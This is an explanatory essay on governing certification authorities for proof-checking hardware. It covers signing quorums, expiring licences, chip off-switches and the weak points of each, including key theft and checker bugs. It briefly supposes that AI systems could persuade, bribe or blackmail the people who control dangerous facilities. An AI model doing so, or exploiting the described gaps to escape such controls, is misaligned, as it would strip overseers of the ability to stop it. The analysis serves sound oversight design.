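# Who controls the certification authority for proof-checking hardware

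## What a proof-checking device is and what its authority decides

Proof-checking hardware is a proposed type of machine that carries out an action only after it has received and checked a mathematical proof that the action obeys a written safety rule. The machine could be a DNA synthesiser, a drone or a chip that runs artificial intelligence. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed such devices in *Provably safe systems* (2023) as a defence against AI systems much cleverer than people. They argue that no intelligence, however great, can prove a falsehood, so an untrusted AI could operate dangerous equipment safely if the equipment required a proof for each action.

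People write a proof-checking device's safety rule, hold the secret key that lets the device recognise the genuine rule, and can withdraw permission or change these arrangements. The authority is the body or bodies with these powers. It could use them to block lawful work or spy on users, and even a well-meaning authority could have its keys stolen or switch off every device by mistake. Which institutions should hold these powers depends partly on how proofs and signatures work.

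### Proofs and checkers

A formal specification is a rule written in a language so exact that a program can apply it without judgement. For example, "the program never writes past byte 800" is a formal specification if writing and byte are exactly defined, but "the program must behave" is too vague to be one. A machine-checkable proof is a list of steps, each of which either states an agreed starting point or follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A proof checker is a small program or circuit that checks each step in order and accepts or rejects the whole proof.

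*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example from Linux, which lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, after an automatic safety check. One program writes two records end to end into a space of 800 bytes. The first record takes up *u* bytes, where *u* can be anything from 0 to 800, and the program allows the second at most 800 − *u* bytes. The second record therefore ends at *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800 at the latest and cannot overrun the space. The check still rejects the program because it tracks the range of each number separately, so it adds a start of up to 800 to a length of up to 800 and gets a possible end of 1,600.

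The remedy is for the user's side to attach a proof. The proof here has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. It assumes that the second record overruns and derives a contradiction. The checker in the kernel does not have to work out that the two numbers are linked, because the proof already shows it.

George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University worked out this division of labour in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a scheme in which the operating system publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants to run code inside it must attach a proof that the code follows the policy. Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the filter ran at full speed with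 no further checks. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the altered package either fails the check or is still safe.

Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it defeats experts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) compares this to a puzzle, where a finished solution is easy to check however long it took to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 binary symbols, and someone looking for a proof may have to search among them, whereas a checker reads one string from beginning to end. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for MetaMath, a language for fully formal mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python, short enough for a person to read, and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. In their view, people need to understand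 only the specification and the checker, and can leave the proof, which may be far too long for anyone to follow, to machines.

This is a strong argument, but it depends heavily on the checker being right. Metamath has over a dozen checkers, written by different people in different languages, which lowers the risk that one defect lets a false proof through, according to the project page of one of them, Levien's *mmverify.py*. A single device in the field would normally have only one checker. Cai and colleagues examined an earlier research checker for the Linux kernel, about 5,000 lines of C, and found 13 bugs. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong, and for some kinds of step it accepted whatever conclusion the user had written down. They mark one of the 33 steps in the proof above as unchecked. They then forged proofs that would have let unsafe programs through. Their replacement is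 an improvement because it comes with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness, but it still relies on a C compiler and on the part of the kernel that works out what needs proving. A device's owners therefore have to trust whoever supplied the checker as well as whoever wrote the rule. The proof-carrying code system in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* has the same two trusted parts, the specification and the checker.

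### The acceptance rule

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from software to physical equipment with the provable contract, which they define as "secure hardware that controls action by checking compliance with a formal specification". They present it as a generalisation of the smart contract, which is code that a blockchain executes automatically. A provable meta-contract is secure hardware that controls how people may create or change other provable contracts. It might define a voting procedure for updates, or require every contract to obey local law.

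For a device whose rules come from outside and change over time, the acceptance rule has two halves:

1. The checker accepts the attached proof that the requested action satisfies the specification, and
2. the specification and the checker both carry a valid signature from a key that the device trusts.

The device acts only if both hold. The word "valid" needs some vocabulary.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from any file. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint. A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret signing key computes from the fingerprint, and that anyone can check with a matching public number. To give trust a starting point, the manufacturer builds in a root key that the device trusts from the day it leaves the factory. The holder of a root key can also sign certificates, which are statements that another key belongs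 to a named party and may sign certain things, so trust passes down a chain. Revocation is the withdrawal of a certificate, key or approval before it expires.

The checker is typically part of the firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware, so whoever can replace the firmware can replace the checker. An old specification with a mistake in it still has a valid signature after a corrected version comes out. Rollback protection stops the device from accepting the old version. The device keeps a counter that only goes up, and it rejects any version with a lower number.

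Bribes and threats cannot make a proof correct, but a signature depends entirely on who has the signing key, which is just a number. Someone with the key doesn't need false proofs, because they can sign a specification that permits everything, against which any request has a one-line proof. They can also sign a specification that nothing satisfies, which stops the whole fleet even though every machine is working properly.

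Necula hoped to get rid of signatures. His *Proof-Carrying Code* called trusting signed code "weak because of its dependency on personal authority", since trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. He could do without signatures because the machine that ran the code also set the policy. If the policy comes from somewhere else, the machine must be able to tell a genuine policy from a false one, so it depends on personal authority again, this time over the policy instead of the code. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that AI systems could persuade, bribe or blackmail the few people who control dangerous facilities, and they want provable contracts to take the decision out of those people's hands. It seems to me that they do not escape the dependency either, because a voting procedure for updates relies on voters who hold keys.

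The proof also doesn't protect anyone from a bad rule. If the specification is wrong, the device will still act on a correct proof that an action satisfies it. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but forgets to require that their dates and destinations match. An AI agent could prove at every step that it had kept the contract and still leave the family with a useless trip. Tools that translate plain requests into circuit designs have the same problem. According to *CktFormalizer* (2026), an accepted proof does not establish that the formal specification captures what the person asked for. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), which describes how AI agents moved a verified compiler from one proof language to another in six weeks, identifies the danger that a statement is mistranslated but its proof is flawless. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more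 of the remaining risk lies with the people who write the statements.

### Five powers and a fleet of synthesisers

An invented case helps distinguish the powers. A company in country A sells 600 benchtop DNA synthesisers, machines that print strands of DNA to order, to hospitals and universities in countries A, B and C. Each machine prints a sequence only if the request includes a proof that the sequence lies outside a signed hazard specification ("the list").

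Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a device that decides by itself can enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot, while a device that checks proofs can enforce any precise rule and leave the hard work to the requester. The list in this example can therefore cover whole families of sequences as well as exact ones, using a formal model of which variants would behave like a listed hazard. If it held only exact sequences, each machine could look the request up without a proof. No proof about the model can settle whether the model is true to biology. The machine also won't print a safe sequence if the laboratory cannot find a proof, so whoever drafts the list also decides how much work it takes to comply.

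The authority over this fleet has five separate powers:

1. Writing the specification, that is, deciding what goes on the list.
2. Signing it, which turns a draft into the rule that the machines apply.
3. Issuing approvals, for instance to a vaccine laboratory with a good reason to print something on the list.
4. Revoking approvals and disabling machines.
5. Changing who may sign.

If the company may edit the list, it can add a new hazard overnight. But the company answers to the courts and ministers of A, so a laboratory in C may suddenly find that the machines will no longer print sequences it needs for its research. Edits can also go wrong by accident. If a clerk mistypes an entry, the dangerous sequence is no longer on the list, so a requester can prove that it isn't listed and all 600 machines will print it.

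After a theft, everyone would want someone to be able to stop the stolen machine within minutes. But whoever has that power could send the same command to every machine in a country and halt its hospitals, perhaps during an outbreak or a trade dispute. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a version of this power for AI chips, in which the hardware needs a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens to keep running, so the issuer can shut everything down by ceasing to issue them. They propose it as a safety feature, which it is if the issuer can be trusted.

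The fifth power is the power to replace the keys. Someone must be able to install a new signing key if a thief copies the old one. Whoever can do this can also lock out every other party, appoint new drafters and disable whatever they like, so this power includes the other four. Designers usually propose dividing it, for example by k-of-n approval, where a change needs signatures from at least *k* of *n* named key holders. B and C still need to know how many of those key holders are theirs.

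### How far such devices exist

Benchtop synthesisers, one part of the fleet, are already on the market. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* says the industry is international and the rules that apply to it have gaps. NTI (2023), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that many possible forms of oversight depend on manufacturers to screen customers and sequences, which would leave much of the authority with those companies by default.

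The closest working parallel to the chain of approvals is SecureDNA, the screening system described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), though it compares orders with a database of hazards and does not check proofs. A Swiss foundation issues certificates to national biosafety authorities, which issue them to local biosafety officers, and so on down to individual researchers, who can then order the hazardous DNA their local authority has approved. The same foundation is also at the top of a second chain, in which it certifies synthesis companies and machine makers, and each machine has a certificate that goes with every order.

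*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-protected processor, or flexHEG, that sits between an AI chip and everything the chip connects to, and can enforce rules on what the chip does. If someone breaks into its enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys, and it could also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it may matter in some scenarios that separate parties design and make the processor and the enclosure, which would increase the number of organisations involved in building the device.

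Prototypes that check proofs before acting are easier to find in software. Cai and colleagues ran their checker inside the Linux kernel, on programs in real use and on 1,891 separate proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues have built the formal core of the Airlock, a program that executes an AI agent's payments, bookings and other actions only when a checked proof comes with them. They leave to future work whether people can write good contracts for it and whether agents can find proofs in time. The Airlock has no central authority, since the two parties to a contract write and sign it themselves. This works for a family and a travel agency, but it would not work for the synthesisers, where the rule exists to protect people outside the contract and to bind some who would rather not sign. Ciliberto and colleagues grant that deciding which agreements to permit "requires a broader institutional account".

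No authority over a fleet of this kind has a long public record, so evidence about how one would behave has to come from related sources. Design papers and theory can show what an arrangement would achieve if everyone kept to it. Companies that sign website certificates and software updates have held real keys under attack for decades, though they mostly vouch for names and files and do not write safety rules. Their failures are also more likely to be recorded than their successes, so a collection of cases is a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Measurement studies are better for that, where they exist. Court records show what governments have demanded of key holders, at least in the disputes that became public. For the position of B and C, the most useful histories are probably those of the internet's root and of the agreements by which countries accept each other's security certificates.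 The dispute over tracking and licensing AI chips is the closest hardware case, but it is still going on, and many of those who make claims in it have something to gain or lose.

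## Who signs updates and licences in the published designs

Tegmark and Omohundro say little about the voting procedure that a meta-contract might contain, and they don't specify who votes, how many votes are enough or who chooses the voters. They come closest to naming an institution when they compare AI with medicines. A drug company has to convince government-appointed experts that its product meets certain standards, and they want AI developers to face a similar test, with hardware enforcing the result. The standards would be "agreed upon by society". For medicines, setting such standards takes a great deal of law and committee work, and Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the social design of contracts still needs enormous work.

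The token scheme for AI chips comes closest to a signing arrangement. A regulatory agency would issue tokens to each project it approved, and the project would distribute them among its machines. The sketch includes no check on the agency.

Later papers go much further, though nearly all of them are about AI chips, not synthesisers or drones. The chips they describe check signatures, and sometimes rules about use, but do not require a proof. The papers are therefore useful for understanding the signature half of the acceptance rule, the half that gives the authority its power. James Petrie wrote or co-wrote at least four of them, so agreement among those four is closer to one opinion than to four.

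### Counting signatures on an update

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Onni Aarne start from the way consumer devices already update. The manufacturer signs new firmware with its private key, and the device installs only firmware with a valid signature, so one company decides everything. Petrie and Aarne replace the single signature with approval by *k* of *n* parties, so that no single party can impose excessive restrictions on the rest. They give the procedure as a short piece of code. Its inputs are the new firmware, the signatures that came with it, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number *k*. It works like this:

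1. Calculate the hash of the new firmware.
2. Take the signatures one at a time. Skip any from a signer who is not on the list, and any from a signer who already counts.
3. Check each remaining signature against the hash, using that signer's public key. If it is valid, add the signer to the count.
4. Accept the update as soon as the count reaches *k*. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

Suppose the 600 synthesisers accept an update if at least three of five parties sign it: the company, the health regulators of countries A, B and C, and an independent laboratory. A new hazard list arrives with five signatures, two from the company and one each from A's regulator, C's regulator and a ministry that isn't one of the five parties. The code ignores the ministry's signature and the company's second one, counts the other three, and accepts the list. B's hospitals get the new list even if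 B's regulator objected.

The hash covers the whole file, so nobody can gather signatures for a mild update and attach them to a harsh one. However, the code contains no dates, so signatures don't expire, and a signer cannot withdraw one. If the company has two signatures on a draft, it can hold the draft until a friendlier official takes over at one of the other regulators. Rollback protection would eventually block the draft, but only on machines that had installed a later version.

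Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of change could need different numbers of signatures. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while changing one setting within a range fixed in advance might need a smaller majority. For the synthesisers, a new proof checker could need all five signatures and a new entry on the list only three. The printed code has a single threshold, *k*, for all updates, so a real device would also need a rule that sorts updates into kinds. Whoever wrote that rule would have a good deal of influence over which changes passed easily.

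An update can also change *k* or the list of signers, so a quorum can take away the other signers' say over later updates. The company, A and C could together sign an update that removes B and the laboratory and lowers *k* to 1. Requiring all five signatures for these changes would prevent this, but then losing a single key would make such changes permanently impossible.

A firmer defence would be a layer of the device that no update could change. This was part of David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEGs. He wanted each set of rules to limit what later sets could contain, so that no future majority could, for example, make the devices report to the authorities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, drops this as probably infeasible for early devices. The designers would need a formal language for rules, exact definitions in that language of things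 like backdoors, and a bottom layer of firmware that was right the first time, because nobody could correct it. The meta-contract that Tegmark and Omohundro imagine, which would limit other contracts, would face the same difficulty. The people with the power to set the rules might also be unwilling to limit themselves. Petrie and Aarne offer a smaller version, a baseline ruleset that lets a device keep working at reduced performance whatever the signers do. If that ruleset had a security flaw, nobody could repair it without the users' cooperation.

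Petrie and Aarne would also like the signatures to be quantum-resistant. The usual methods rely on calculations that a large enough quantum computer could reverse, which would let an attacker work out private keys from public ones. Since the public keys are not secret, the attacker could forge five signatures almost as easily as one, and *k*-of-*n* approval would give little protection.

Signers also need to know what the others have signed. Three of the five might secretly approve a special version for the machines in one country. As Petrie and Aarne point out, anyone can prove that a party signed an update by showing the signature. Proving that a party did not sign one is much harder, and would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report on treaties,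 suggests that approvers could keep their keys in devices that number each signature. If B has published 40 signatures and its device's counter stands at 41, the other signers know that one is missing. Neither the signatures nor the counters show which update a particular machine has installed, so the machine has to sign a statement that identifies the rules it is running.

The update process exists only as pseudocode, an informal description of a program, and Petrie and Aarne report no device that runs it. They outline four development projects, costing $10 million to $100 million in total: a tamper-evident enclosure, the processor, a log of the chip's computations, and automatic checks on that log. The processor would include circuits for checking signatures. None of the projects covers who would hold the signing keys or how the holders would look after them.

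### Licences that run out

An owner who dislikes a new rule can choose not to install the update. This does no harm if the device is only meant to make claims about its own use, because its signed statements will show that it is following the old rules. If everyone has to obey the new rule, Petrie and Aarne propose a licence, a signed permission to run for a limited time. Each licence would state the lowest firmware version that may use it, and the device would stop if its version was too low or its licence had run out. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for at most three months. Shorter licences would bring new rules in faster, but they would make more work for owners and leave them less time to find a remedy if the signers stopped issuing them. The licences can arrive by any route, including a one-way link that lets nothing out of a secure site.

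Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) works out how offline licensing could function on existing chips. He wanted to enforce US export controls by making smuggled chips useless. He credits the idea of offline licensing to two reports from January 2024, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers and the other by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute.

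In Petrie's design, the regulator signs each licence, a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. His example allows 10^15 cycles, a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory and checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If the chip is switched off before then, it loses the remaining cycles.

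Petrie would keep chip makers out of licensing decisions because they have a conflict of interest, such as wanting to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. They would only pass on licences that the regulator had already signed. But in his design the chip finds the regulator's public key in its firmware, which the maker signs, so whoever holds the maker's key can replace the regulator or remove the licensing by signing new firmware. He also warns that a thief with the maker's key could make altered firmware look legitimate.

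If the regulator's key leaks, chip owners can sign their own licences. Petrie proposes requiring signatures on each licence from several regulators, or from some fraction of an approved group, such as two-thirds.

Owners might also save up licences to keep working through a halt. A regulator could discourage this by requiring signed evidence from each chip that it had used its earlier licences before issuing it more. Each licence might have to last longer than the regulator would like, because the safest place to record used licence numbers is a set of microscopic fuses that the chip can blow only once. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these fuses to spare.

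Petrie did not build the system, but he estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. He relied on public documents, which suggest that NVIDIA's H100 chip already has the necessary security features. He accepts that physical attacks could defeat the system, although he thinks they would be expensive to repeat on thousands of chips.

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) aims to make the licence check much harder to remove. It proposes scattering thousands of small independent circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would control a simple, essential job, such as sending data left or right, and would generate a nonce, a random number used only once. The owner sends the nonces to the authoriser, who signs a licence for each. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever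 the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. Old licences cannot be reused because each is signed for a single nonce. To bypass the check, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Petrie would have the maker wire the authoriser's public key into the circuit. This closes the gap in the 2024 design, because new firmware could no longer change who the authoriser is. However, nobody could replace or cancel a stolen key. Petrie would limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys, and by requiring a quorum of independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use a key. A destroyed key would be worse for owners than a stolen one, because every chip that depended on it would stop permanently. Petrie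 therefore wants encrypted backups in several parts of the world.

One of his calculations assumes a thousand blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day. This comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second, too many for a human board to consider one by one. People would presumably approve an owner or a group of chips, and computers with constant access to the keys would do the signing. Such keys are harder to guard than keys taken out of a safe a few times a year to sign an update.

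The paper does not cover how the authoriser should decide. Petrie mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible authorisers, and he leaves to future work a scheme in which several bodies must agree before chips may run. He gives estimates of size and a list of attacks with countermeasures, but no prototype.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how one state could check that a rival was keeping to an agreement on AI. If the inspecting state issued the licences, it could shut down the other's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that a small, known group of the inspected state's own chips could issue them instead, while the inspectors monitored all communication with those chips. This would give the inspectors "visibility but not veto power". They would learn about a hidden data centre because its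 chips would need licences too, but they could not turn the chips off. Baker and colleagues would keep spare licensing chips in highly secure places in case an enemy sabotaged the originals.

They mention this arrangement only in a footnote. Their working paper is based on published research and 18 expert interviews, not a trial, and they say that many of the technologies in it have yet to be built or stress-tested. They also doubt that current AI chips are secure enough for such uses, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's products for protecting computations. If the chip maker is untrustworthy, they think revoking keys may be a feasible way to transfer its power to approve system software to the inspecting side.

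### When all must sign and when any may sign

Petrie and Aarne's counting code could serve for licences as well as updates, but a higher *k* makes updates safer for users and licences riskier. If the signers are the governments of A, B and C and all three must sign, any one government can keep a new restriction off everyone's machines by refusing to sign an update, but it can also cut everyone off by refusing to sign a licence. Users are safer if any one of the three can issue a licence, because a machine then stops only if all three refuse.

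| What the signature is for | What one government can do alone | What a thief gains from one key | Effect of losing one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update, all three must sign | Block any change, including a repair | Nothing without the other two | No more updates |
| Update, any one may sign | Impose any rule | Control of the rules | Slight |
| Licence, all three must sign | Stop the whole fleet | Nothing without the other two | The fleet stops when its licences run out |
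| Licence, any one may sign | Keep any machine running | Unlimited licences | Slight |

If *k* of *n* signers must approve, a thief needs *k* keys to forge an approval, and it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block one. Raising *k* therefore makes forgery harder but blocking easier. Petrie's remedy for a leaked regulator key has this drawback. If two of three regulators must sign each licence, a thief needs two keys, but two regulators who refuse to sign can switch off chips that the third wants to keep running. If all three must sign, any one regulator can switch the chips off.

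Letting any one government issue licences also means that the most lenient one sets the standard. If a synthesiser were stolen, governments A and B might refuse to renew its licence while C kept renewing it through carelessness or spite. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows for this arrangement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes one central licensing authority, as part of a "Compute Pause Button" that could halt the training of very large AI models worldwide. That authority could stop every chip by refusing licences, but anyone who stole its key could unlock them all. A single authority suits the paper's purpose, since a global pause would mean little if each government could exempt its own companies.

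*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a mutual veto in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power through licences. The blocs would not be expected to use it often, but a state that was falling behind could threaten to use it to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. A narrower veto, covering only new kinds of training run, would spare ordinary users but would be harder to implement. Both are options in a policy paper, and no group of states has tried either.

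A device that needs both updates and licences can lose the protection that an all-must-sign rule seems to give. One danger comes from compulsory updates. If a machine must install a newly signed update every three months or stop, a government that declines to sign shuts the machine down as well as blocking the new rule. The companion report on treaties notes that an approver might refuse in order to shut machines down.

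The other danger comes from whoever renews the licences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a licence for current chips that a regulator or the other party to an agreement could sign. The signer could make renewal depend on whether the chips report their activity or location. This condition needs no firmware change, so nobody else can veto it. Suppose B vetoes an update that would make every synthesiser report its customers' names to A. If every licence needs A's signature, A can refuse to renew until the laboratories send the names by post. B's veto therefore protects the laboratories reliably only if they can also get a licence without A, for example from B alone.

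A device that needs no licence is the hardest to cut off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* comes close to recommending this design as the best way to keep the spirit of Dalrymple's original idea. Owners would use their chips only to back up claims about what they had done, and perhaps to make binding promises for a fixed period. Nobody could force an update on them, so they could ignore a new rule for as long as they liked. That may be acceptable for a chip whose owner wants to reassure a rival, but it is much harder to accept for a machine that can print a pathogen's DNA.

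## What theory says about vetoes, quorums and expiring rules

If owners must accept new rules, the authority needs a way to agree on rules and retire old ones. The fullest analysis of both is an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the treaty report by Aarne and Petrie. They write about states and AI chips, but most of their reasoning applies equally to the 600 synthesisers. In their basic arrangement, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each change. Each ruleset expires on its own date, perhaps three months away. If the approvers can't agree on a successor, a smaller number of them can extend the existing ruleset.

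### Vetoes and weighted votes

Aarne and Petrie value the veto because it stops one group of states from using the chips for political ends. But it also lets the approver who worries least about a danger decide when everyone acts on it. Suppose A's regulator would put a family of sequences on the list at a 1% chance of misuse, B's at 5% and C's at 20%. Even if all three agree on the evidence, the machines will keep printing those sequences until the estimate reaches 20%. A fourth approver cannot lower that threshold but may raise it. A larger and more varied set of approvers therefore protects users better against abuse, but reacts later to real dangers and takes longer to negotiate.

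Small states have little reason to join a system that three or four large ones control. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the small states could form a bloc and share one signature.

The main alternative is to give each state a number of votes and let a supermajority decide. Large companies might also have enough bargaining power to get votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block a change alone. They put that number at *n* − *k*, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number needed to pass a change, but this is one vote too few. With 100 votes and a threshold of 75, a state needs 26 votes to block a change, because if it has only 25, the other 75 are enough to pass it.

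A state without a blocking share has good reason to worry, because a rule that applies to everyone can still hurt only one country. The others could slow down a type of chip that only their rival uses, or list a family of sequences that only C's vaccine laboratory works on. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect large states to bargain for a de facto veto. They also see an argument for letting a supermajority overrule any state, because it could then restrain one that was becoming too powerful. States might agree to this if none of them could predict which one the others would turn against.

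### Rules that expire

The authority can't reliably cancel an old rule by sending a message, because the device's owner can block it. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* treats an expiring permission as the only reliable remote off-switch. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, a clock inside the device times each update, and the device locks if the owner hasn't installed a new one before the old one expires. The first updates might last only a month, so that approvers could fix bugs quickly. Later ones could last longer, unless AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

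Without expiry, the approvers would have to ask owners which version they were running and punish those who fell behind. If devices can return to an earlier version, an owner can evade the new rules by proving that it has installed them and then going back to the old ones. If devices can't, a state can delay the update until its rivals have installed it, and for a while it will be the only one able to do what the new rules forbid.

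Any approver can demand concessions in return for its signature, because refusing to sign an update can shut machines down. This is known as hold-up. The threat is worst from an approver that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, since its machines would keep working while everyone else's stopped.

This is why Aarne and Petrie let a smaller group extend the current rules. Suppose three blocs must all sign a new ruleset but any one of them can extend the old one. No bloc can then force concessions by threatening to let the rules expire. But after all three have signed a stricter ruleset, one of them could secretly extend the old one and use it in some of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer ruleset existed. If extensions need two signatures, no bloc can do this alone, but two blocs can again force concessions from the third by refusing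 to sign. Aarne and Petrie say some people might welcome that leverage, because the two could use it to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

Another remedy for secret double signing is for chips to report which version they are running, although a state might smuggle some chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit. The devices that number each approver's signatures could also refuse to sign two rulesets for overlapping periods, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

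One could also see the hold-up as desirable, since AI development would then need the consent of all the main parties. The hold-up would be easier to accept if the lock applied only to research chips, while chips that run finished models kept working under a restricted baseline ruleset. Similarly, hospitals might continue to print long-established sequences on synthesisers while work on new ones waited for an agreement.

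### Five key holders

To see how much the choice of *k* matters, suppose that five parties hold keys to the synthesisers and that, in a given year, each has a 5% chance of losing control of its key to someone else and a separate 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign. Assume also that these events are independent across holders. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief needs at least three keys. There are ten ways to choose three holders out of five, so the chance that exactly three lose control is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Adding the chances for four and five brings the total to 0.116%. Blocking a signature also takes three holders, so it is equally likely.

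The last two columns of the table no longer assume that all the holders act independently. They assume instead that three of the five are in one country, where a court can order all three to sign or all three to refuse. Each kind of order has a 5% chance, which replaces the three holders' separate risks.

| Signatures needed | Forgery, independent | Blockage, independent | Forgery, three under one court | Blockage, three under one court |
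|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% | 14.3% | 0.013% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 5.2% | 0.49% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 0.49% | 5.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% | 0.013% | 14.3% |

With independent holders, 3-of-5 looks like a sensible compromise. Requiring all five signatures almost rules out forgery, but the authority would be unable to act in more than one year in five. If any one signature is enough, the authority would almost always be able to act, but forgery would be possible in more than one year in five.

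When a single court has power over three of the five key holders, a 3-of-5 rule is 43 times as easy to abuse and gives no more protection than a single key. The two holders abroad make no difference, because the court's three can approve anything without them and two are too few to approve anything themselves. A 4-of-5 rule looks much better in this case. It cuts the chance of forgery to a tenth of the 3-of-5 figure and makes blockage hardly more likely, since the court can block approval by itself under either rule.

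Even a small shared risk can outweigh the separate ones. If the holders keep their independent 5% risks and there is also a 1% chance that a court orders three of them to sign, the risk of forgery under 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. Spreading the keys across countries helps. With two holders in country A, two in B and one in C, and a 5% risk for each country as a whole, a forger needs any two countries and succeeds 0.73% of the time. Counting signatures does not reveal these differences in risk, because the five keys are distinct in every case.

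Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, did similar calculations for rollups, which already use something like the proof-checking device. Rollups are services that process transactions in bulk and report the results to Ethereum. A rollup can use a proof system to check the results and a security council, a group of key holders, to override the proof system if it goes wrong. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025), each council member has a 10% chance of being "broken", meaning that they sign the wrong thing or fail to sign the right one. The chance that at least four of seven members are broken is then 0.27%. He warns that the real chances are not independent, since members might collude, or someone might coerce or hack them all in the same way. In the stronger 6-of-8 council, six of the eight members must agree to an override, and at least three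 must come from outside the main organisation, which is enough to block one.

### Fixed rules, updatable rules and designs in between

A manufacturer could avoid most of these questions by building the specification permanently into the machine. Nobody could then change the rule by stealing a key, and no court could order a change. But nobody could correct a mistyped entry either, or add a pathogen that biologists described a year later. Whoever wrote the rule would have settled it for the life of the machines. Owners could get a better rule only by buying new machines, which would give power over the rules back to the manufacturer. An updatable rule can be corrected, but whoever controls enough signatures can also change it to suit themselves.

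Buterin's model can help decide whether people should be able to override the checker. He compares a 4-of-7 council with complete control, a 6-of-8 council that can override the proof system, and a proof system that nobody can override. The 6-of-8 arrangement fails if the proof system breaks while three or more members are broken, or if six broken members force through a false result. The first failure has a probability of 3.8% times the proof system's own chance of failing, and the second 0.0023%. These figures make the 6-of-8 override the safest of the three if the proof system's chance of failing is between about 0.0024% and 7%. Below that range, having no override is safer, and above it, full council control is safer. Few new checkers could justify the confidence needed to go without an override, and the early Linux checker in which Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs certainly couldn't.

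Several designs allow repairs but limit what a captured council can do. One lets the council act only if the checker is demonstrably faulty. *The endgame for decentralization in the op ecosystem is stage 2*, from the rollup project Optimism, repeats Buterin's rule that no group may override bug-free code, "even unanimously". The rollup runs at least two independent checkers, and the council may step in only if they disagree. In Buterin's version, the council must choose one of their answers rather than supply its own. If the synthesisers had two checkers, key holders could settle a disagreement over one sequence but could not approve a sequence that both had rejected. This design doesn't protect against a bad specification, since both checkers would apply it faithfully.

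A delay gives people time to notice a change before it takes effect. *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, an earlier proposal by Buterin, requires two of three different checkers to approve a result. The council may change one checker immediately but must wait 30 days to change the others, so an attacker who captures the council can corrupt only one of the three in the first month. Buterin also suggests letting any one council member delay withdrawals for a week or two, so that a bug does not force six people to sign in a hurry.

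Delays are a problem for the synthesisers because urgent changes may be both the most useful and the most suspicious. A new pathogen ought to go on the list the same day, but a ministry that wanted to stop a rival's vaccine research would also call its change urgent. A sunset clause, which makes a rule lapse on a set date, is a reasonable compromise. Three of the five holders could add an entry immediately, and it would lapse after 30 days unless all five confirmed it.

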